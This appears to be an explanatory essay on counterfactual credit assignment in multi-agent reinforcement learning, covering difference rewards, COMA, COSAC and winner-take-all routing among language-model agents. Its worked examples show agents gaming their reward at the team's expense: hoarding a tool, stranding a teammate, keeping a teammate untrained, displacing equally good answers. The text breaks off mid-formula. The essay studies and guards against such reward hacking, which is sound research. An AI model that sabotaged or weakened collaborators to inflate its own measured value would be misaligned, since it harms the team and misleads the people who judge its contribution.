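# Strategic manipulation of counterfactual credit by learning agents

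## What is counterfactual credit, and what counts as manipulating it?

A team member's counterfactual credit is the team's result minus an estimate of what the result would have been if that member had been absent or had acted differently. Researchers use it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, and economists use a closely related measure to set payments. An agent manipulates its counterfactual credit when it raises that credit without helping the team, for instance by making its teammates less able to manage without it.

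Designers need such a score when agents share a reward. They can often measure the whole group's performance as a single number, the team reward G, but not what each member contributed. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call this the structural credit assignment problem. Their example is robotic soccer, where a learning algorithm has to judge one player's part in winning.

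The simplest training scheme gives every agent G itself as its reward. Whatever raises an agent's reward then also raises the team's, but agents learn poorly this way in large groups. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003), describe a signal-to-noise problem in which so many other agents affect G that each one can hardly detect the effect of its own choice. They tested this on a collection of faulty measuring devices, where each agent decided whether to include one device in an average and the goal was to minimize the average's error. With 100 agents, those that learned from G struggled, and those that learned from a form of counterfactual credit did best. Their advantage over a simple search procedure grew with the size of the group, up to a factor of twenty at 1,000 agents.

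### How a learner uses a reward

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a sequence of states. A state is the complete situation at one moment, such as the position and battery charge of every robot. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each available action in each state, and those probabilities depend on a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

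Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters slightly after each trial. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, is the basis for the method in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020). It shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and shifts them further when the return is higher. Actions that tend to precede high returns therefore become more frequent. The designer can replace the return with another number, such as counterfactual credit.

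### The difference reward

The standard form of counterfactual credit is the difference reward. For agent i it is

D_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)

where a_i is the action the agent took, a_-i stands for the actions of all the others, and c_i is the default: the action, policy or absence that replaces the agent in the imagined case. The second half of the formula is the subtracted term, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the baseline.

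In this example, three rovers, A, B and C, can visit three sites: a ridge worth 6 points, a crater worth 4 and a dune worth 3. G is the total worth of the sites that at least one rover visits, so a second visit adds nothing. A and B both drive to the ridge, C drives to the crater, and nobody goes to the dune. The default is for a rover to be absent.

| Rover | Team reward | Subtracted term (team without this rover) | Credit |
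|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the ridge | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, at the ridge | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C, at the crater | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Under plain G, all three rovers would have received 10, including the redundant ones. If A drives to the dune instead, G rises from 10 to 13 and the subtracted term for A stays at 10, so A's credit also rises by 3, from 0 to 3. Researchers call a reward factored if it ranks an agent's own choices exactly as the team reward does. The difference reward is always factored within a single move, because A's actual choice appears only in the first term.

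B's credit has also changed, from 0 to 6, although B did nothing new. With A gone from the ridge, B is the only visitor there. This makes B pivotal, meaning that its presence changes the outcome, given what the others do. An agent's credit therefore depends on its teammates' situation as well as its own conduct.

The calculation also holds everyone else's actions fixed. To score A, it removes A and leaves B and C exactly where they drove, although a real team of two might have spread out differently. This frozen counterfactual needs only the record of what happened and the formula for G. A replayed counterfactual, which lets the others respond to the change, needs a simulator or a second trial. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a 1999 report by Wolpert and Tumer, counts the freezing as a strength because the counterfactual need not obey the system's own dynamics, so nobody has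 to model those dynamics to compute the credit.

### The two classical defaults

Difference rewards go back to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's work at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000 on collectives, meaning large groups of learning programs with one overall goal. They started from the G that somebody wants and asked which private reward each program should receive so that programs greedily pursuing their own rewards produce a high G. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) discusses two such rewards, which differ only in the default.

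For the wonderful life utility, the designer picks one default move in advance and "clamps" the agent to it in the subtracted term. If that move amounts to removing the agent, the credit compares the actual world with one in which the agent never existed, as in the Frank Capra film that gave the utility its name. The default can also be a move that no agent could make. In experiments on when to visit a bar, Wolpert and Tumer got good results with a default of attending fractionally on every night of the week, and removing the agent did consistently worse.

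The bar problem is a small example of what counterfactual credit corrects. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer had 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend. A night's value rose until six agents attended and fell after that (for y visitors it was proportional to y·e^(−y/6)). Some agents learned from an equal share of their own night's value, others from the value of all nights together, and others from the wonderful life reward. Over 50 runs, the wonderful life agents converged to the best possible result and the equal-share agents did worst. When a seventh visitor joins six, the formula gives a drop in the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. The newcomer still receives 0.31 under an equal share, while the difference reward is −0.03.

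The aristocrat utility replaces the default with the agent's own policy. It subtracts the average team reward over all the moves the agent might have made, each weighted by its current probability. Suppose rover A picks the ridge half the time and each of the other sites a quarter of the time, while B is at the ridge and C at the crater. The average team reward is then 10.75, so A earns −0.75 for the ridge or the crater and 2.25 for the dune. The dune still leads the ridge by 3, as it does under G and under the fixed default. Wolpert and Tumer derive this version as the one that, under mild approximations, gives the clearest learning signal. But they note that once an agent starts learning from the new reward, its probabilities change, and the reward no longer matches the policy it was supposed to average over. The fixed default avoids that problem, but the choice between the two also affects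 what an agent can exploit.

Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA; Foerster et al., 2018) extends the own-policy default to tasks with many steps. It replaces the immediate team reward with a learned estimate of the return and subtracts the average of that estimate over the agent's possible actions. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats COMA as the canonical example of a counterfactual baseline.

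### Credit inflation

Credit can rise because its first term rises, as when A finds the dune, and then the team gains as much as A does. It can also rise because the subtracted term falls, which need not help anyone. Credit inflation means raising one's credit by acting in a way that leaves the team's result unchanged or makes it worse.

A cannot do this within a single move, because the subtracted term does not depend on A's own action. It can if it also has an earlier move. Suppose that before the rovers set out, A can block the charging point, which leaves B with an empty battery and carries no immediate penalty. If B is charged and heads for the ridge as before, A does best by visiting the dune. The team then earns 13, and A's credit is 3. If B is stranded, A goes to the ridge itself. The team earns 10 and would have earned 4 without A, so A's credit is 6. Blocking the charging point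 therefore doubles A's credit while reducing the team's earnings by 3 points.

Blocking the charger lowers the teammates' stand-alone value, which is what they could achieve from a given state onward without the agent. An agent can also make itself needlessly pivotal by making the outcome depend on its action when the team could have done as well without that dependence. Or it can exploit the default action, which stands in for its absence, by steering toward situations where that action would have turned out badly.

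All of this can happen even when every term is computed exactly. Agogino and Tumer describe a further problem caused by poor information. If an agent sees only part of the state and computes its difference reward from that part alone, the reward is no longer factored, and the agent can raise it with actions that lower G. Better measurement would fix this problem but not the one with B's battery.

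"Strategic" here does not imply that a learner plans or understands what it is doing. Each learner in the 1999 bar experiments kept seven numbers, its estimates of the reward for each night, and after every week it moved one of them toward the reward it had just received. Such a program has no representation of its teammates, let alone of a counterfactual. If blocking the charger tends to precede higher credit, the learner's estimate for blocking rises and it blocks more often. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, by Wolpert and Tumer, likewise bases its theory on a "purely behaviorist approach" that avoids having to interpret what a device is trying to do.

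### Two uses of credit

Whether an agent gains by inflating its credit depends on how the credit is used. One use is as a signal for a single update, where the credit scales the update to the actions it scores and is not added to later credit. COMA uses credit this way, as does *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a method for collaborating agents whose actions may be single tokens of text or whole turns. It updates agent k using the team's reward minus the reward without k. In this use, the subtracted term is meant only to reduce noise. It leaves the average direction of the update the same as under G alone, as long as it does not depend on the actions it helps to score. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), on training single language agents, warns that a reference that changes with the chosen action can reverse the direction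 of training.

The other use treats credit as a quantity that an agent accumulates, is rewarded with, or is selected by. The two uses give different results in the rover case. COMA would score A's decision about the charger by everything the team goes on to earn, which is 10 if A blocks the charger and 13 if A leaves it free. Subtracting the same number from both scores still leaves blocking 3 points behind, so the update makes blocking less likely. If A is instead trained on the sum of its difference rewards for each move, with absence as the default, it learns to block, because the first move earns nothing either way and the second earns 6 after blocking and 3 otherwise.

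In 1999, Wolpert and colleagues limited their assurance for the wonderful life utility to systems in which a change to one group of agents has no later effect on the agents outside it, and an empty battery is such an effect. They also distinguished a reward, which reflects the system at one moment, from a utility, which can depend on an agent's whole history. Researchers still use sums of credit. Castellini and colleagues train on a "difference return", the discounted sum of an agent's difference rewards from one step onward, but they use the own-policy default, so the arithmetic differs from the rover case.

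Counterfactual credit has long been linked to payment. Wolpert and Tumer liken G to a company's bottom line, the agents to its employees and their private rewards to performance-based pay. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, combines the wonderful life utility with the payment rules that economists call Groves mechanisms. The best known of these is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG mechanism, which leaves each participant with its marginal contribution to the total value. Credit can also be used to select agents, without money or gradients. A designer who ranks a hundred trained agents by accumulated credit, copies the top ten and deletes the rest will favour any agent whose habits happen to leave its teammates unable to manage without it, even if no update rewarded those habits.

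## When can an agent gain nothing by inflating its credit?

In a game where every agent moves once, at the same moment, no agent can inflate its difference reward. The proof takes two lines. Let a and a′ be any two actions open to agent i, while the others do a_-i:

D_i(a, a_-i) − D_i(a′, a_-i) = [G(a, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)] − [G(a′, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)]

= G(a, a_-i) − G(a′, a_-i)

The subtracted term is the same in both brackets and cancels, so switching from a′ to a changes the agent's credit by exactly as much as it changes the team reward. This makes the difference reward factored.

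The argument works for any default. Suppose the designer gives rover A an odd default, visiting the dune, while B is at the ridge and C is at the crater. The subtracted term becomes 13, so A earns −3 at the ridge and 0 at the dune. The dune still leads by 3, as it does under G. The subtracted term doesn't have to estimate anything, either. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) restates Wolpert and Tumer's general rule that a reward stays factored if the designer subtracts any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions.

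Parkes uses the same cancellation to show that honest reporting is a participant's best choice under Groves payments. A participant's payoff is its own value, plus the value the others report, plus a term that depends only on the others' reports. Honest reporting maximizes the sum of the two values, which is the only part of the payoff the participant's report can affect.

### The condition for a learning update

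A learner never gets to compare two actions with everything else held fixed. It takes one action per trial while its teammates vary theirs, and its policy moves in the average direction of many noisy updates. For training, then, the subtracted term is harmless if it leaves that average alone. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, give a condition under which it does. They study teams of language models that share one reward, but the mathematics covers any agents that learn by policy gradients. It needs four symbols:

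- H is the history, meaning everything that happened before the agent acted. In a team of language models it is the prompt and the outputs of all earlier agents.
- A_i is the agent's output, drawn from its policy given H.
- B_i is the baseline, or subtracted term.
- Ψ_i is the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of A_i. It is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that output more probable.

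Each trial moves the agent's parameters along Ψ_i · (G − B_i). The condition is

E[B_i | H, A_i] = E[B_i | H]

where E[X | Y] is the average of X among cases with the same Y. Imagine an observer who knows the history and forecasts the subtracted term. The condition holds if learning what the agent did would not change the forecast. In that case

E[Ψ_i · (G − B_i)] = E[Ψ_i · G]

and the right-hand side is the gradient of the team's expected reward.

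The proof has to show that E[Ψ_i · B_i] is zero. It starts from the fact that the score averages to zero in any given history. Weighting each output's score by the output's probability π(a | H) gives

E[Ψ_i | H] = Σ_a π(a | H) · ∇log π(a | H) = Σ_a ∇π(a | H) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the parameters are. The baseline term then vanishes:

E[Ψ_i · B_i] = E[Ψ_i · E[B_i | H, A_i]] = E[Ψ_i · E[B_i | H]] = E[E[Ψ_i | H] · E[B_i | H]] = 0

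The first equality follows from averaging B_i with H and A_i held fixed, which is allowed because H and A_i determine the score. The second follows from the condition. The third holds because the score averages to zero within each history.

The charger in the rover example illustrates the condition. Suppose rover A currently leaves the charger free with probability 0.8 and blocks it with probability 0.2, and one parameter controls the choice. The score is 0.2 for leaving it free and −0.8 for blocking it. Subtracting the same number from the team's earnings in both cases doesn't change the average update, because 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The team earns 13 with the charger free and 10 with it blocked, so the average update is 0.16 × (13 − 10) = 0.48 toward leaving it free. Now suppose we instead subtract what the team would earn at the sites without A. The credits are then 3 for leaving the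 charger free and 6 for blocking it, as before, so the average update is 0.16 × (3 − 6) = −0.48, which pushes A equally hard toward blocking.

The condition requires only that the average of the baseline B_i not change with the agent's output. B_i may depend heavily on what the teammates did, which is how it removes their luck from the agent's signal, and its spread may vary with the agent's output. B_i can also be a very poor predictor, which makes learning noisier but does not bias it. Ben-Gal and Tong note that their argument is identical for a perfect predictor and an untrained one.

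If every action in every history has its own parameter, any violation of the condition shifts the average update. In a neural network, however, many situations share the same parameters, so the errors from a violation can happen to cancel and leave the average update unchanged.

### COMA and tasks with many steps

COMA meets the condition in tasks that last many steps. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out its formulas before adapting the method to teams whose members can drop out partway. COMA rests on a value Q(s, a), which is the team reward at the current step plus the expected discounted sum of all later team rewards, when the team takes the joint action a in state s. The baseline and the credit, which COMA calls the advantage, are

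b_i = Σ_a′ π_i(a′ | o_i) · Q(s, (a′, a_-i))

advantage_i = Q(s, a) − b_i

where o_i is what agent i observes of the state. The baseline is the own-policy default applied to Q.

The condition holds at every step if H is the state s, including what each agent observes. Given the state, the agents choose their actions independently, so agent i's action carries no information about a_-i. The baseline depends only on the state, agent i's policy and a_-i, so knowing agent i's action does not help to forecast the baseline.

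The other safeguard is that COMA subtracts a baseline once per decision, from a value that already includes future rewards. Suppose rover A blocks the charger half the time, and afterwards picks the ridge half the time and each of the other sites a quarter of the time. The team can expect 10.75 if the charger is free and 7.75 if B is stranded. The baseline for the charger decision is their average, 9.25, so blocking earns −1.5 and leaving the charger free earns +1.5. If A blocks and then drives to the ridge, the drive earns 10 − 7.75 = 2.25. This makes A more likely to pick the ridge when B is stranded, which is right because nobody else will visit it, but COMA never adds the 2.25 to the score for blocking.

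Q also counts rewards that arrive after the agent has left the task. Cohen and colleagues describe self-sacrificing moves, in which an agent enables its group to earn a reward later but leaves the task immediately. Such a move can still have a positive advantage.

Cohen and colleagues cite the original COMA paper for the result that learning with this baseline converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve. A team can therefore settle on a mediocre policy, as it can when it learns from G. The guarantee also depends on Q, which in practice is a learned estimate. An error in b_i does no harm on average as long as the condition holds, but an error in Q(s, a) can vary with the agent's own action. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore do not include the difference between two learned estimates among the signals guaranteed to follow the team's gradient.

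### Teams that act in order

Many teams do not choose simultaneously. In a pipeline of language models, a planner writes a plan, a programmer reads it and a reviewer reads the program. The actions of the "others" then include replies to the agent's own action, so a baseline that uses them can carry the agent's influence. Deshmukh and colleagues deal with this in COSAC by letting the baseline depend only on earlier actions. For the agent in position k it is

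b_k(a_<k) = E[R | a_<k]

where R is the team reward and a_<k stands for the actions of everyone before k. The average covers the choices agent k might make under its current policy and the later agents' responses to each of them. The credit is R − b_k. Because a_<k is part of the history, the baseline is a constant once H is known, and the condition holds automatically.

Deshmukh and colleagues call this credit the Sequential Aristocrat Utility, after Wolpert and Tumer's own-policy default, and describe it as the counterpart of COMA's advantage. They also prove that, among all baselines that use only earlier actions, its baseline alone minimizes the average squared credit after averaging over the later agents' responses.

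Suppose the rovers move in order. C drives to the crater, A chooses next, and B then takes the most valuable unvisited site. If A picks the ridge or the dune, B takes the other and the team earns 13. If A joins C at the crater, B takes the ridge and the team earns 10. Averaging over A's usual probabilities gives a baseline of 12.25 whatever A does, so A's credit is 0.75 for the ridge or the dune and −2.25 for the crater. If the baseline instead held B's actual reply fixed, it would be 10 after the ridge and 10.75 after the dune, and A would learn to prefer the ridge even though the dune is equally good.

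Computing the average exactly would require many extra runs. COSAC instead fits a model of the team reward to the trials it already has, and samples the later agents' responses from their current policies. The model is usually a sum of separate contributions from each agent's action. Both halves of the credit then come from the fitted model, and errors in the first half can depend on the agent's own action. Deshmukh and colleagues bound the resulting bias, which disappears when the fit is exact.

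When the additive model fits poorly, the benefit can disappear. In one test, two agents earned +1 if their numbers were both odd or both even and −1 otherwise, a rule that no sum of separate contributions can represent. The additive model explained 18% of the variation in new rewards, and the agents' regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward over training, was 0.144. Agents that learned from the team reward alone had lower regret, at 0.104. After Deshmukh and colleagues added a term for every pair of actions, the model explained 64% of the variation and regret fell to 0.084.

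In a set of artificial one-round tasks, the results depended on team size. With ten agents, COSAC's average regret was 0.102, against 0.125 for agents trained on the shared reward. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better. A four-model programming pipeline had 61% less regret with COSAC than with the shared reward, but one of the ten programming tasks accounted for most of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. Across all ten, COSAC did better on four, tied on two and did worse on four. These experiments measured how quickly teams learn, and each agent acted only once per round, so no agent could set up a larger credit for later. Deshmukh and colleagues leave open tasks with several rounds of decisions.

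### Pay for being picked

Winner-take-all training, a common alternative to counterfactual credit, shows what goes wrong when an agent's reward depends on its effect on the other agents. In a routed system, several language models answer the same question and a router picks one answer to deploy. Only that answer earns a reward, and winner-take-all training gives all of it to the model that wrote the answer.

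Ben-Gal and Tong work through a two-agent case in which the router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Agent 1's contribution is the expected team reward minus what the team would earn if agent 1 were removed and the router always deployed agent 2's answer.

| Correct answers | Expected team reward | Winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
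|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing, because the team would have scored 1 without it. Winner-take-all still gives it a reward of 0.8 for being picked. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2, so an agent can gain by displacing a teammate whose answer was just as good.

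Ben-Gal and Tong prove the corresponding result for learning. A winner-take-all update follows the gradient of the agent's own expected earnings. This gradient differs from the team's by exactly the earnings that changes in the agent's parameters take from its competitors. This bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers, because the agent then cannot displace any competitor.

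Subtracting the reward that the router would have delivered without agent 1 avoids the problem, because agent 1's answer does not affect that reward. The designer still has to compute that reward carefully. Suppose three agents compete, and the router picks uniformly at random 30% of the time and otherwise picks in proportion to a weight based on how good each answer looks. Agent 2 has a weight of 2 and a correct answer, while agent 3 has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer. If the designer removes agent 1 and reruns the rule on the other two, the expected reward is 0.617 whatever agent 1 wrote.

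Simply rescaling the original probabilities for agents 2 and 3 to sum to 1 would let agent 1 lower its own subtracted term by writing answers that the router weights more heavily, whether or not they are better. The term would fall from 0.621 to 0.585 as agent 1's weight rose from 1 to 7.

Even less obvious leaks can bias the update. In Ben-Gal and Tong's training method, each agent answers a question several times, and the update compares each answer's signal with the average for that agent's other answers. They examined a baseline that depended on the agent's other answers to the same question but not on the answer being scored. In 40 small systems where they could calculate the effect exactly, the median bias was 17% of the true gradient's size, and the largest was 2.1 times its size.

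### Tests in training

Ben-Gal and Tong also trained teams of nine agents on grade-school maths problems. Every agent was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, with its own trainable weights. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six formed two groups of three, and the members of a group started out identical and saw the same questions and rewards. One member learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all, and one from an estimate of its removal contribution. Comparing members of the same group kept differences between teams out of the result. The main test used 15 teams across three learning rates, which gave 30 groups. Ben-Gal and Tong fixed the design and the statistical test before training any of these teams.

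After 500 updates, the agent trained on its contribution beat the one trained on shared reward in 24 of the 30 groups, by an average of 8.8 percentage points in accuracy (p = 0.000075). Much of that gap came from the highest of the three learning rates, where four of the ten shared-reward agents, but none of the contribution-trained agents, ended more than five points below the untrained model. This fits the noise that Ben-Gal and Tong had measured beforehand. For one of the two groups, the contribution signal's noise was 41% of the shared reward's in a team of three and 9% in a team of nine. In an earlier experiment with three agents, where there was less noise to remove, no signal was clearly better than the others.

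The experiment does not show that counterfactual credit resists manipulation, because the router picked answers at random and no agent could gain by displacing a competitor. All three signals had the same average direction, and winner-take-all was unbiased here. The contribution signal did better than winner-take-all in 21 of 30 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

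Eight small simulated systems provide a closer test of the incentive, because their router did respond to the answers. On average, agents given a shared reward closed 98.9% of the gap between their starting performance and the best possible, and agents rewarded for their exact removal contribution closed 99.8%. Winner-take-all agents closed 84.8% and ended below the shared-reward agents in all eight systems. In these systems, agents rewarded for being picked learned to get picked at the team's expense, while agents scored on their contribution did not. But each agent made only one choice per round, at the same time as the others.

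### How an action can still reach the subtracted term

These guarantees cover one decision at a time, and they hold only if the agent's action does not affect what the designer subtracts from the team reward. An action can still affect the subtracted amount in three ways.

An agent can inflate its credit through later states. For example, rover A can block the charger, which lowers the term subtracted at its next decision. This matters for an agent that adds up its credit over several steps.

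The subtracted term can also depend on the agent's own action through its teammates' responses. This happens when teammates see the action and respond to it, and the designer holds those responses fixed in the counterfactual. Even a single update can then point in the wrong direction.

The agent's remaining way to inflate its credit is to influence what its teammates learn. The lemma assumes that their policies are fixed when an action is scored, but the action also affects the experience they learn from, and so how well they will perform without the agent in later trials.

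## Can an agent gain by weakening what its teammates can do without it?

An agent can gain by weakening what its teammates can do without it if it adds up its difference rewards over several steps, as the rover that blocked the charging point did. A second example replaces the charger with a shared tool and includes a loss to the team when the tool is damaged, so we can work out how large that loss can be before the agent no longer gains from the damage.

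### Hoarding a shared tool

Agents A and B work together for two steps. At step 1, A either leaves a shared tool with B or locks it away, and locking it away lowers the team's reward by 1. At step 2, A either helps or idles. With the tool shared, the team earns 11 if A helps and 10 if A idles. With the tool locked away, B can do nothing alone, so the team earns 10 if A helps and 0 if A idles. A's default actions are to leave the tool with B at step 1 and to idle at step 2.

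| A's actions | Team reward, step 1 | Team reward, step 2 | Team total | Credit, step 1 | Credit, step 2 | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, then help | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share, then idle | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hoard, then help | −1 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Hoard, then idle | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The team does best if A shares the tool and then helps, but A gets the most total credit by hoarding the tool and then helping. Hoarding raises A's credit from 1 to 9 and lowers the team's total from 11 to 9.

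Each credit in the table is correct for the state in which its step begins. Locking the tool away causes a loss of 1, and A's credit for doing so is −1. Once the tool is out of B's reach, A's help is worth 10, and A ought to help. A designer who checked each step separately would find nothing wrong. But when A adds the credits, the 10 from step 2 also counts in favour of locking the tool away at step 1, which made B helpless.

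The same thing shows up in the formula. If s_t is the state at step t, A's total credit is

Σ_t D_i = Σ_t G(s_t, a_i, a_-i) − Σ_t G(s_t, c_i, a_-i)

The first sum is the team's total. The second replaces A's action at each step with the default but keeps the state, which A's earlier actions helped to produce. Switching from sharing to hoarding lowers the first sum by 2 and the second by 10, so A's credit rises by 8. In general, an agent gains whenever its actions lower the subtracted sum by more than they lower the team's total.

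The resulting loss to the team can be very large. Suppose locking the tool away subtracts k from the team's reward instead of 1. Hoarding then gives A a total credit of 10 − k, and sharing still gives it 1, so A prefers to hoard for any k below 9. At k = 8.9, hoarding reduces the team's total reward from 11 to 1.1, but A still gets 0.1 more credit than it would by sharing.

### How a learner arrives at hoarding

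A can learn to hoard by ordinary trial and error. Suppose it estimates the total credit that follows each action in each state, and begins by trying actions at random. Its estimate for helping approaches 10 when the tool is locked away and 1 when the tool is shared. The estimate for locking the tool away adds the immediate −1 to the best estimate for the next state, so it approaches 9, while the estimate for sharing approaches 1.

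A policy-gradient learner also learns to hoard the tool, and its updates favor hoarding from the start. If A helps half the time at first, it can expect a total credit of 4 after locking the tool away and 0.5 after sharing it. The team can expect a total reward of 4 if A locks the tool away and 10.5 if A shares it.

Discounting later credit makes little difference here. If A multiplies credit from step 2 by a discount factor γ, hoarding is worth 10γ − 1 and sharing is worth γ, so hoarding wins whenever γ is above 1/9, and γ is typically set to 0.9 or higher. An agent that ignored later credit would share the tool, but it would also never give up credit now to get more later. The incentive to hoard is stronger in longer tasks. If A has to lock the tool away only once and five jobs follow, hoarding earns A 49 in credit and the team 49, while sharing earns A 5 and the team 55.

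Castellini and colleagues expect training on the difference return to help the team because, they write, a sequence of actions that improves the difference return also improves the global return. The tool example is a counterexample when the default is fixed, but its numbers do not carry over to the default that Castellini and colleagues use, which is based on each agent's own policy.

An agent working alone does not have this problem. Agogino and Tumer consider one agent that crosses a grid and collects a reward on each move. To score its choice at one square, they replace that choice with a null action that ends the run, so every reward from then on is zero, and subtract the resulting total from the actual total. If the full path earns eight rewards and the null action replaces the third move, the first two rewards are subtracted, and the credit is the sum of the other six, which is the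 ordinary return from the third square onward. The agent earned the first two rewards before it reached that square, so its choice there cannot change them.

When several agents share the grid, the others keep earning after one of them has stopped. Agogino and Tumer note that the effect of removing that agent is then "system dependent" and leave the case to further research. An agent's earlier moves can also reduce what the others earn after it stops.

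### The effect set

Early work on the theory of collectives included a warning about this. Parkes writes that when a system runs over several periods, it is not in general enough to replace the agent's own states in the subtracted term, because the agent's earlier strategy can affect what other agents later do and believe. The designer must also replace every state of the other agents that the first agent may have influenced. These states and the agent's own make up its effect set.

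Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) formally define an "effect set" in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. A system's history can be pictured as a grid with one row per agent and one column per time step. Each cell holds everything relevant about one agent at one moment, including the internal parameters of its learning algorithm. The effect set of an agent's starting state is all the cells that would change if that state changed. This set can differ between histories, so they also define a version that combines the effect sets from all possible histories. Without the combined version, an agent might alter the subtracted term by changing which cells the designer replaces.

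Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, apply the definition to an agent's state at any time, not only at the start. Their credit is

G(ζ) − G(CL_σ(ζ))

where ζ is the complete history, σ is a set of cells, and CL_σ is the operation that sets those cells to a fixed value such as zero. They prove that this credit is factored for the agent's state at time τ if σ is the effect set of that state. The proof is the same cancellation as in a single simultaneous move. Nothing outside the effect set responds to the agent's choice, and everything inside it has a fixed value, so the choice cannot change the subtracted term.

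In the tool example, A's choice at step 1 affects where the tool is at step 2, how much A's help is worth, and what B can produce. If the designer sets all of this to zero, the subtracted term is 0 whether A shared or hoarded. A's credit for the first decision is then 11 for sharing and 9 for hoarding, the same as the team's totals.

The usual credit at step 2 is computed by replacing only A's help. This covers the whole effect set of the decision to help, but not that of the decision to lock the tool away. In Wolpert and Tumer's theorem, each decision has its own credit and effect set, and they allow an agent's private utility to change over time. The theorem doesn't justify adding the credit for step 2 to the credit for step 1.

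Replacing the full effect set can make the credit noisier. Wolpert and colleagues measure how strongly an agent's utility responds to its own state compared with the states of all the others, and call this ratio learnability. They show that counterfactual credit should be much more learnable than the team reward when the replaced cells are a small part of the system. When the replaced cells cover everything, the subtracted term is a constant, and the credit is exactly as noisy as the team reward. This happened in the tool example, where A's credit for step 1 became the team total. Designers adopt counterfactual credit mainly for its clearer signal, so they have a reason to replace less than the full effect set.

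### Working with an incomplete effect set

Wolpert and Tumer left influences out in their own application, routing data packets through a network. Each agent decided where a router should send its packets, and the goal was a low total cost for all traffic. A router's cost depended on its average load over a recent period, so a packet sent through it could also raise costs for later packets.

They ignored several of these influences to keep the calculation manageable. A routing decision can change what other routers observe about the network, and therefore where they send their packets. It can also change what other routers learn and add to the recent average load at neighbouring routers. They call their estimate of the effect set "clearly rather poor", and acknowledge that credit based on an incomplete effect set is not exactly factored. They also say that they sometimes exclude known influences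 because including them would add more noise than it is worth.

The routers still did well. The cost per packet was up to 32% higher under an idealized shortest-path method, even though that method had exact information about loads. So a rough effect set can be good enough when the omitted influences are small. However, the experiment was a weak test of the incentive to hoard, because each router's credit covered only one wave of traffic, so no router could gain credit later from harm it had done earlier.

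Wolpert and colleagues did add up credit over time, with a fixed default, in their version of the bar problem. They justify this by arguing that one agent's choice of night has only a small effect on the others' rewards and mainly affects the agent's own later choices, so the effect set is approximately the agent's own states. Parkes makes the same point about any one-stage game that agents play repeatedly. The bar offers the same seven nights every week, whatever happened the week before, and there is no equivalent of a tool that one visitor could lock away.

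The good results in the bar problem fit this reasoning. So little carried over from one round to the next that adding up difference rewards was safe, and it also sped up learning. When all seven nights counted equally, agents trained on the team reward needed about 6,500 weeks to reach the best possible outcome, more than 30 times as long as agents trained on the summed difference rewards.

*QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Agogino and Tumer, compares learning methods on a traffic congestion problem, where time matters more. Their method for tasks with many steps did significantly better than a standard learner that received single-step counterfactual rewards. That is a reason to prefer credit designed for long tasks, but we can't tell from it whether the agents with single-step rewards had been making one another's position worse or had simply learned more slowly.

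### Holding back a teammate's learning

An agent can also weaken its teammates by affecting what they learn, one of the influences that Wolpert and Tumer left out. Suppose A does the tasks, and B would do them if A were absent. A succeeds 90% of the time. B improves only by practice, and working alone it succeeds 20% of the time if untrained and 80% if trained.

A's credit per task is therefore 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if B never practises, and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 if it does. Over 100 tasks, A's credit totals 70 if B never practises and 10 if it does, although the team can expect 90 successes either way. An untrained B hurts the team only when A is unavailable. If A is unavailable for 20 of the 100 tasks, the team can expect 88 successes with a trained B and 76 with an untrained one. A's total credit for the other 80 tasks is 8 if B is trained and 56 if it is not.

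The counterfactual is again accurate. An untrained B really would succeed only 20% of the time, so a better estimate of what the team could do without A would change nothing. In the tool example, a new trial could start with the tool back in place, but here B would still be untrained, because its parameters carry over from one trial to the next.

### Why ordinary training misses this route

If A updates its policy from one episode at a time, it gets no credit for keeping B untrained. B's skill is fixed within an episode, so whatever A does to B's practice changes that skill only in later episodes, after B's next update.

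For example, let x be the share of practice jobs that A lets through to B, and let b be B's current success rate alone. Suppose that intercepting all the practice jobs takes A some effort and lowers the team's success rate on the current task by 0.01. A's credit for this task is

0.9 − 0.01(1 − x) − b

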